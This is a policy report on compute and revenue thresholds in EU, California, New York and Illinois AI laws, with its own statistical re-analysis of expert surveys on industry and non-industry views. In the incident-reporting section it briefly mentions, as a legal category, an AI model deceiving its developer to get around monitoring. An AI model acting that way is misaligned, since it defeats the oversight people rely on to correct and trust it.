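# Industry and non-industry views on regulatory thresholds for AI

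## What AI thresholds and notification rules are

In AI regulation, a threshold determines which models and developers a rule covers. Legislators often pair it with a notification requirement, which obliges developers to tell a government or other body when they cross the threshold, plan a model or have an incident. As of December 2026, such rules apply in the European Union and California, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four jurisdictions identify the most advanced systems by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

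People in industry tend to disagree with people in government, universities and civil society about where to set thresholds and how much developers should have to report. This is awkward for rule-makers, because the companies that a strict rule would burden also hold much of the information needed to write a good one.

### Training compute

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count measures total work done, not speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. Actual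 training would take longer because it runs below the rated speed.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because for a language model it depends mostly on two design choices. One is the number of parameters, N, the numerical values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, D, the word fragments that the model processes during training. The usual approximation is

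C = 6ND

The 6 is a count of operations per parameter per token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the sum is 2 + 4. (Where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number in use.)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times the European threshold and 4% below the 10^26 threshold that the three US states use.

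The 400-billion-parameter model is only 4% below the threshold, so whether the law applies can depend on what counts as training. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of in 2024. An extra 1% would leave the model under the threshold, but an extra 14% would take it to 1.09 × 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would apply. Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, the total also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again each time.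 There is no agreed standard for measuring compute, so two honest companies could report different totals for the same work.

Regulators like compute for practical reasons. A developer can find out early whether a law will apply to a planned model. Compute also rises with cost. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that frontier training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers without a written exemption. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing how the model works. However, compute predicts capability only roughly. Heim and Koessler want to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, which would then determine the required safeguards.

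### Capability, risk and entity thresholds

A compute threshold is a specified amount of training compute. The main alternatives measure something more directly related to the danger, or a characteristic of the company.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon, and usually comes with safeguards that the developer must apply once a model crosses it. A risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm. Heim and Koessler accept that both track danger better than compute does, but they object that neither works as an early filter, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An entity threshold depends on features of the developer, such as annual revenue or research spending, which are easy to check but provide little information about any particular model.

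Actual laws mix these. In the EU, the legal category is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", and the test is capability. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and it is presumed to do so if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model itself (European Commission, 2025), and a provider (the EU's term for the company that puts a model on the market) can try to rebut the presumption.

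SB 53 contains all four kinds of threshold. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations. The entity threshold is annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation counts as large. The statute also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets numbers for severity but not for probability. The legislature left capability thresholds to the companies, and each large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

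### Coverage, notice and changed conduct

Arguments about thresholds often fail to distinguish three burdens: being covered by a law, having to notify someone, and having to change what one does. These burdens don't always occur together.

The law would cover a California developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and has revenue of $300 million, but its obligations would be light. It would have to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to write a safety framework, and the statute's civil-penalty clause names only developers above the revenue threshold.

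"Notification" also means different things in different places. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. None of the three state laws contains an equivalent. In New York, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its names, offices, major owners and contact people. The statement does not have to list how much compute any model took, though the supervising office can ask for more information. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state,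 and each day's delay can cost $1,000.

The EU goes furthest in requiring companies to change their conduct. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and secure them against theft and attack. California and New York require large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework but has little say over how demanding the framework is. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit of compliance.

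Someone who opposes a 10^25 line may be objecting to any of these burdens. A survey question about the line alone cannot tell which.

### The rules in December 2026

The table sets out the four regimes. "Large" means a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Regular notice to government | Incident deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
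| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the line | Without undue delay | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Large developers: summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
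| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Large developers: the same summaries, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Large developers: the same summaries, plus a disclosure statement every year | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

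The state rows follow the legislative texts, and the Illinois row uses the version the state Senate passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same compute and revenue thresholds for the enacted law, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same incident-reporting deadlines. California's start date comes from Cal OES (2025), the emergency-services office that receives the state's incident reports. New York's governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue threshold.

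New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's 15 days, and it can also start running earlier. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. Few events qualify in any of the three states. The theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only type of incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

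Penalties differ more than deadlines. California caps them at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a provider 3% of global turnover or €15 million, inspect its models, and restrict their access to the market, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported when those powers began. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million.

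The EU's 10^25 threshold is also the one under most pressure to change. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010; at that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although it can do so without new legislation. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, and the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above 10^26 in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department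 of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025. The order set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It was mostly a reporting rule. Companies training or planning a model above 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

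### Who counts as industry

"Industry" includes at least five groups. Frontier developers train models at or near the highest current capability and bear the heavier duties. Smaller developers may fall below every threshold, exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, or expect to cross one soon. Investors hold stakes in both kinds of developer. Trade associations represent members that can include chip makers, cloud providers and firms that only buy AI. Individual employees have salaries, and often shares, that depend on the company, but their opinions may differ from its position.

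Non-industry is just as mixed. It includes regulators and other officials, academics, civil-society organisations, and nonprofit groups that test models or study policy. Open-source developers fit neither side well, since some are volunteers and some work for large firms. For California's yearly review, SB 53 lists academics, industry, the open-source community and governmental entities separately. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. The EU uses a two-way split in its own advisory body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the AI Act Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a Portuguese analytics company to represent commercial views and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views.

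The border between industry and non-industry views is blurred, and a person's employer is a weak guide to what they will say about thresholds. Governments sometimes argue on companies' behalf. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Companies sometimes ask for rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Non-industry researchers also draw on industry work. Heim and Koessler, who wrote from a policy research centre, recommend measuring compute using guidance from the Frontier Model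 Forum, a body that frontier developers set up.

Funding and career moves further blur the line between industry and non-industry views. Some think tanks take corporate funding, and others depend on donors with strong views about AI risk, so nonprofit status doesn't prove neutrality. An engineer who leaves a frontier developer for a government institute no longer counts as industry, but has the same knowledge and may still own shares in the developer. Current employees can also disagree with their employers. SB 53 protects some of them by barring developers from retaliating against staff responsible for critical safety risks who tell the authorities, with reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

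## The OECD expert survey that measured the private-sector gap

The most direct measurement of the disagreement comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In autumn 2024, its staff and outside researchers asked AI experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports the results and compares private-sector answers with everyone else's.

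Private-sector respondents were close to neutral on using compute thresholds to pick out models for scrutiny, while other respondents mostly favoured it. Both groups favoured requiring developers to notify an independent public body when they exceed a capability threshold, but the private sector favoured this less strongly. The comparison probably includes only 12 private-sector respondents, and the difference on compute thresholds is more statistically robust than the difference on notification.

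### Who took part

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. The other 111 were AI researchers outside it, at universities, nonprofits and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In all, 166 people took part (43.8%) and 116 finished. (The paper puts the number who did not finish at 55, although 166 minus 116 is 50.)

The question about sector was optional and came at the end, so people who stopped partway through the survey never reached it. Among those who answered, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector, 20.7% in civil society and 7.7% elsewhere. These shares are consistent with a total of 116 people, which would mean about 25 from the private sector.

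"Private sector" here means business of any kind, and respondents chose the label themselves. The 54 entries in the published list of respondents include people from Google, Microsoft, IBM, the consulting firm PwC and several small AI companies. One entry lists four Microsoft employees, which suggests that they answered as a team. No entry lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, though some of the unnamed respondents may have worked there. The results therefore describe people in business who follow AI policy, and are weak evidence about frontier developers.

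Most invitees came through a nomination system. Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for its expert network, governments nominate members, as do four groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. Members should exercise judgement regardless of their own interests or those of the body that appointed them. The OECD also adds experts to balance the network. Business nominees therefore do not formally speak for industry, and they are not a random sample of it.

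Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "I don't know". *Mean agreement* is the average rating, so 0 is neutral and 1 means "somewhat agree". Expert surveys often use this scale. One example is *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), which polled people from AI labs, academia and civil society.

### The five reported gaps

Schuett and colleagues reported sector averages for five of the 98 statements. They left out any statement where the confidence interval for the gap included zero, which means the data were compatible with no difference. They did not say how many statements remained, but the five appear to be the ones with the largest gaps.

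| Statement | Private mean | Non-private mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify AI systems that need further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 | −0.955 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models | −0.417 | 0.515 | −0.932 |
| Developers should notify an independent public body if they exceed capability thresholds | 0.500 | 1.333 | −0.833 |
| The limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 | −0.788 |
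| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 | −0.780 |

The compute statement describes a mild use of compute, as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Private-sector respondents still did not support it on average, but their average of −0.167 is so close to neutral that they are better described as divided than opposed. No statement in the survey mentioned a number of FLOP, so the result can't show whether private-sector respondents would prefer 10^26 to 10^25, or whether some would accept a compute threshold if it were high enough.

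The open-model result is harder to interpret because separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are broadly available, could be stricter or looser than those for other models. A respondent might have disagreed because they feared extra rules for open models, or because they thought open models should get no special exemption.

The private sector agreed less on notification, but its mean of 0.5 was still halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree". The statement concerned capability thresholds, whereas the EU's two-week notice depends on compute. Schuett and colleagues did not publish sector means for notification at compute thresholds.

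Mean agreement with notifying a public body at compute thresholds was 0.79 across all sectors. If the sector gap for this proposal was no larger than 0.78, the smallest of the five published gaps, the private-sector mean was at least about 0.2, by this reference's rough calculation. The same assumption gives roughly 0 for notifying the government. Neither figure would indicate opposition, but the true gap could have been larger and been left off the published list because the estimate was too uncertain.

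The survey also doesn't establish that the private sector particularly dislikes independent bodies. It had a matching statement about notifying the government at capability thresholds, but the gap for that statement is not among the five. The examples of an "independent public body" were also mixed. They included the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the US Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Some respondents may have been reacting to the prospect of enforcement.

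The last two gaps concern how to set capability thresholds. Private-sector respondents were less worried about the limitations of evaluations, and neutral about deriving capability thresholds from acceptable levels of risk. Together with the compute result, this suggests that they were more comfortable with existing capability tests and less inclined to tie them to an outside standard. That would suit companies that run the tests themselves, but it could also reflect real technical difficulty. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a later meeting with Google DeepMind, Meta, the nonprofit SaferAI and the EU AI Office, where several participants found it hard to translate between risk and capability thresholds.

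The non-private group combines academics, officials, civil society and "other". Schuett and colleagues did not publish separate averages for these groups, so a gap could come mostly from one of them.

### Where the whole sample agreed

Most respondents did not want to rely on compute alone. The statement that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and should not by itself determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks, received mean agreement of 1.20. Mean support was 0.68 for using compute to select systems for further scrutiny, but only 0.28 for using it to define any thresholds, the statement on which experts disagreed most.

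Respondents also rejected a single compute threshold (−0.53) and did not clearly support two or more (0.24). More than 12% chose "I don't know" on each of these two statements, the highest proportions in the survey. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no consensus on compute thresholds in the scientific literature. Some researchers support well-designed thresholds, some want to avoid them, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk. Much of the disagreement about compute is therefore among people outside industry.

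Support for notification was broader. It depended more on what the developer had crossed than on whom it would have to tell, as these full-sample means show:

| Threshold exceeded | Notify the developer's board | Notify an independent public body | Notify the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Not asked | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Capability threshold | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 |

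In the survey, a red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer applied. Respondents supported notification most for red lines and least for compute thresholds, perhaps because a high FLOP count alone is weak evidence of danger. The proposal to disclose publicly whenever a model exceeds any threshold scored 0.81. The private-sector mean for notifying a public body at capability thresholds was 0.5, lower than every figure in the table.

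Respondents had firmer views about who should set thresholds. They agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (a mean score of 1.54, the second-highest in the survey) and that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds (1.44). They disagreed with letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43, the lowest score in the survey) and, less strongly, with letting governments alone set them (−0.42).

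Respondents supported panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, with an agreement score of 1.08. They also supported taking input from companies, which scored 1.12. None of these statements is among the five with a sector gap, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

### The public consultation

The OECD ran a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024 to catch opinions that the survey might miss. Anyone could answer the six open questions in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The secretariat launched the consultation on behalf of three co-chairs: a Berkeley computer scientist, an IBM ethics executive and a German government official (OECD, 2025). Industry therefore had some part in framing the questions as well as answering them.

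Forty-five people took part, at least three of whom also answered the survey, and two analysts sorted the comments by theme. Twenty-five participants said compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 worried that a fixed threshold would become outdated. Nineteen considered compute useful as a proxy for capabilities that allows evaluation before development and deployment. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other types of threshold. Three thought compute thresholds were sufficient on their own, and four strongly opposed using them.

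One participant said that a threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny and reporting every year, while one set too high would have no practical effect. This concern is closer to the dispute over 10^25 and 10^26 than anything in the survey.

Schuett and colleagues did not break the consultation responses down by sector, so the responses cannot confirm the private-sector gap. Participants also chose to take part, and some industry submissions contained little to analyse. In *Comments of ACT* (2024), for example, the App Association, a trade body for small technology companies, took no position on compute thresholds. It referred the OECD to its existing AI principles and to a framework for healthcare AI.

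### Checking the sector comparison

Schuett and colleagues wrote that they used only descriptive statistics because the sample was small. But they also printed confidence intervals for the sector gaps, without explaining how they calculated them. The checks below are this report's own calculations from the published figures.

The interval for the compute statement contains a misprint. The paper gives a gap of −0.955 and an interval from −0.148 to −0.43, which does not contain the gap. The lower bound must be −1.48, because the midpoint of −1.48 and −0.43 is exactly −0.955 and the corrected interval is as wide as the one for open models.

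#### How many people were in each group

The averages also contain information about group size. If 12 people each give a whole-number rating, their total is a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/12. *The GRIM test* (2016) introduced a method that uses this fact to check published averages. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) gives the example of 25 people who supposedly average 6.98 on a seven-point scale, which is impossible because the nearest possible means are 6.96 and 7.00.

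The survey's means suggest as few as 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others. The five private-sector means equal −2/12, −5/12, 6/12, 8/12 and −1/12, and the five non-private means equal 26/33, 17/33, 44/33, 48/33 and 23/33. A group of 25 could not have produced any of the private-sector means, because its averages would have to be multiples of 0.04.

Groups of 24 and 66 could have produced the same means, but only if the ratings added up to an even number in all ten cases. The widths of the intervals also make these larger groups less likely. Taylor's *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis* gives a formula for calculating the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, from an interval. The compute interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 with groups of 12 and 33, but about 1.1 with groups of 24 and 66, which is higher than the 0.97 for the most divisive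 statement in the survey.

The comparison included only 45 of the 116 people who finished the survey, possibly because it was limited to those who rated every statement and never chose "I don't know". The consultation also had 45 participants, but this must be a coincidence, because they had no statements to rate. The 45 people in the comparison look fairly similar to the full sample. Their combined mean is within about 0.05 of the full-sample mean on notification, evaluation limits and basing capability thresholds on risk, but somewhat lower on compute scrutiny, at 0.53 against 0.68.

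The private-sector group had only 12 respondents, so changing one answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would have raised its mean by a third of a point. On the compute statement, the mean would have risen from −0.167 to 0.167.

#### Which gaps could be chance

A gap is more convincing when it is large relative to its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples. For a 95% interval from a large sample, Taylor's method is

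standard error = (upper bound − lower bound) / 3.92

The z-value is the size of the gap divided by its standard error. Assuming the survey used 95% intervals, the standard error for the compute gap is 1.05 / 3.92, or 0.268, and the z-value is 0.955 / 0.268, or about 3.6.

A single comparison normally needs a z-value of 1.96 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The survey had 98 statements, so about five gaps would pass that cutoff by chance even if the sectors agreed on everything. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the cutoff to 3.48.

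| Gap | z-value | Against the 3.48 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds | 3.6 | Passes |
| Compute thresholds for scrutiny | 3.6 | Passes |
| Separate thresholds for open models | 3.5 | Too close to call, given rounding |
| Notifying a public body at capability thresholds | 3.1 | Fails |
| Limitations of evaluations | 3.1 | Fails |

So the evidence for the compute gap is only slightly stronger than the evidence for the notification gap. The z-values also treat the groups as large, whereas Taylor recommends a t-distribution when either group has fewer than about 60 people. A t-distribution allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples, which raises the cutoff to about 3.76 for groups of 12 and 33. Recalculated in the same way, the test values for the compute gap and the gap on risk thresholds are both about 3.7, so none of the five gaps reaches the cutoff,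 though these two come close.

A gap that fails this test may still be real, because the Bonferroni correction is cautious, especially when the same people answer many related questions. Among 98 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce on average only about 0.2 gaps with z-values of 3.1 or more, and the survey found at least five. The answers were not independent, since someone who dislikes regulation will probably give low ratings to many statements, so chance could more easily produce five such gaps than this figure suggests. Some difference in outlook between these two groups of respondents still seems likely, but it is less certain which statements it affects.

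The published gaps are probably too large as well. The largest of 98 differences tend to be ones that chance has inflated, so a repeat of the survey would probably find smaller gaps on the same five statements. The survey could also have missed real differences. With standard errors of about 0.27, the confidence interval for a gap of less than roughly half a point would usually include zero, and Schuett and colleagues would have left that gap out of the ranking.

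#### What the questions left open

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, and note that the sample did not balance private and non-private sectors. They also acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all, and may have implied that they were. Four participants thought the format was unsuitable for capturing diverse opinions.

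Some experts doubt thresholds in general, which makes the sector gap harder to interpret. The OECD reported that when the researchers presented preliminary results in November 2024, participants at the meeting argued that thresholds suit cases where risk rises sharply beyond a certain value, as with speed limits, and may not suit others. Respondents with such doubts could express them in the ratings only by giving particular statements lower scores. A low private-sector score on compute could therefore reflect an objection to compute thresholds, to thresholds of any kind, or to the regulation that might follow.

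The answers are also two years old. Respondents gave them before the EU's notification duty or any of the three state laws applied, when most could only guess what complying with such rules would involve.

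## Other surveys of experts inside and outside AI companies

The private-sector group in the OECD survey was small and probably included few people from frontier developers. One earlier survey, from 2023, asked frontier developers' staff about notifying governments, and its results were in the same direction as the OECD's. Later surveys compared company experts with academics on trust, risk and forecasts, but not on thresholds.

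### The 2023 survey of frontier developers' staff

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus Microsoft and Meta, so the term is close to "frontier developer". Jonas Schuett also led the later OECD survey, and both surveys used the same scale from −2 to 2.

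Fifty-one people answered the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five worked at labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, and respondents could choose more than one sector. Nobody reported working in government, which would receive any notifications.

Respondents answered before any of the laws now in force existed, and five months before Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs. Nearly all disclosure was voluntary at the time.

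Most respondents agreed with most practices. Mean agreement across all 50 practices was 1.39, and only 4.5% of ratings were disagreements. The table shows mean agreement by sector for some of the practices that involve outsiders or would most constrain a developer.

| Practice | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before deploying a model | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
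| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

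Lab staff were less supportive than academics of registering training runs and notifying a state actor before deployment, but they supported incident reporting as strongly as everyone else. Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, while registration and pre-deployment notice reveal a company's plans in advance and give the state a chance to intervene. Lab staff were also the group most willing to let competitors' researchers examine their models, so a wish for secrecy doesn't fully explain their answers.

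Lab staff leaned towards agreement even on the two practices with the clearest gaps. On registering training runs, civil society (1.00) was much closer to the labs (0.87) than to academics (1.64). The statements deliberately did not specify which state actor would receive the information, which may have lowered support in every group.

None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant. The published standard errors show how far short they fell. Lab staff averaged 0.55 on pre-deployment notice and everyone else averaged 1.23, a gap of 0.68. The standard errors of the two means are 0.25 and 0.17, so the standard error of the gap is

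√(0.25² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.30

and the z-value is about 2.3. That would pass the usual cutoff of 1.96 for a single comparison, but with 50 practices the Bonferroni cutoff is 3.29. For registering training runs, the gap of 0.45 has a z-value of only 1.4. With groups this small, a gap on either practice would have needed to be about one point to pass the stricter test.

The sample also limits what readers can infer from the survey about companies' views. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 12 listed a frontier developer as their employer, and 11 of those worked at Google DeepMind. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and respondents spoke only for themselves. A developer's lobbyists, finance staff or product managers might have answered differently.

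Later reviewers raised similar concerns. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), published by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, the reviewer warned that safety-minded people may be over-represented and that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out. A second reviewer, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices, which lab staff could be expected to endorse. This may explain part of the agreement on risk assessments, which some labs already carried out, but not the agreement on incident reporting, an idea that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues took from proposals in the research literature.

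### The claim that lab staff agreed more overall

The survey's own tables do not support one of its main findings, that lab staff agreed with the practices more than other respondents did. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues gave overall means of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society, and reported that lab staff's mean was significantly higher than each of the others (p < 0.001). This finding would be surprising, since it suggests that the people the practices would constrain wanted them most.

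The first problem is that the test treated about 2,000 ratings as independent observations, although they came from about 50 people who gave up to 50 ratings each. Someone who tends to choose "strongly agree" will do so many times, so counting each answer separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The means are also inconsistent with the item-by-item results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety*. Averaging the 50 practice means for each sector gives a different ranking:

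| Group | Reported overall mean | Average of the 50 practice means |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Academics | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 |

On these figures, lab staff and academics agreed with the practices about equally. Weighting each practice by the number of lab staff who rated it raises the lab average only from 1.42 to 1.44, which doesn't remove the discrepancy. The sector table lists 11 academics and 11 civil-society respondents, while the text gives 13 of each, perhaps because the table leaves out people who chose both sectors. But both give 25 lab staff, so a change in membership can't explain why the lab mean differs.

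The reported test statistic for lab staff and civil society is impossible for groups of this size. The Mann-Whitney test compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other, and its statistic, U, cannot exceed the number of pairs. Twenty-five people rating 50 practices give at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people give at most 650, so U can be at most 812,500, but the reported value is 1,106,715. Either the number is wrong or it comes from a different calculation.

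The copy hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, has the same means and test statistics. The claim that lab staff were the most supportive group deserves little weight until someone corrects or explains these figures. The means for individual practices are more useful, but they come from the same data and could also contain errors.

### Academic and company experts in the Pew survey

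The gap between sectors is larger on trust in companies. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported surveys of AI experts and US adults that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran in summer and autumn 2024. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

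The 21-percentage-point gap is in the expected direction, but nearly two in five company experts still lacked confidence in companies. As in the OECD survey, "company" means any private business, so these respondents may work outside frontier developers such as OpenAI, for example as engineers at a bank or a hospital supplier, and have no obvious reason to defend them.

The two groups had similar views of the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 53% of all the experts had little or no confidence in it. The similarity is some evidence against one explanation for the notification gap, that people in industry are reluctant to report to governments because they think less of regulators than academics do. The evidence is only indirect, because a person can consider a regulator competent and still not want to give it commercial secrets.

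McClain and colleagues also found that experts worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it going too far. Their chapter doesn't break down answers to that question by employer. Too few experts from government or nonprofits took part for the chapter to report their results separately, so it compares industry experts only with academics. Academics were also the group whose views on notification differed most from those of lab staff in 2023.

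### Differences over risk and forecasts

People in industry might favour lighter rules because they expect AI to be less dangerous or to advance more slowly. Two other surveys are somewhat relevant to this possibility, although neither included questions about thresholds.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and compared academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Academics were therefore much closer to industry respondents than to safety researchers. Industry respondents disagreed most with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

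These groups are tiny. The published percentages and averages are consistent with about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers, most of the latter from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The small gap between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Both groups differ much more from the safety researchers. In other surveys, a "non-industry" group of safety researchers will therefore look far more worried than one drawn from university computer science departments, so the measured gap with industry depends partly on whom the researchers invite.

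The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel with a larger industry group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes technical staff at frontier developers, leading AI scientists, economists and policy experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 expert respondents, of whom 57 worked in industry, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

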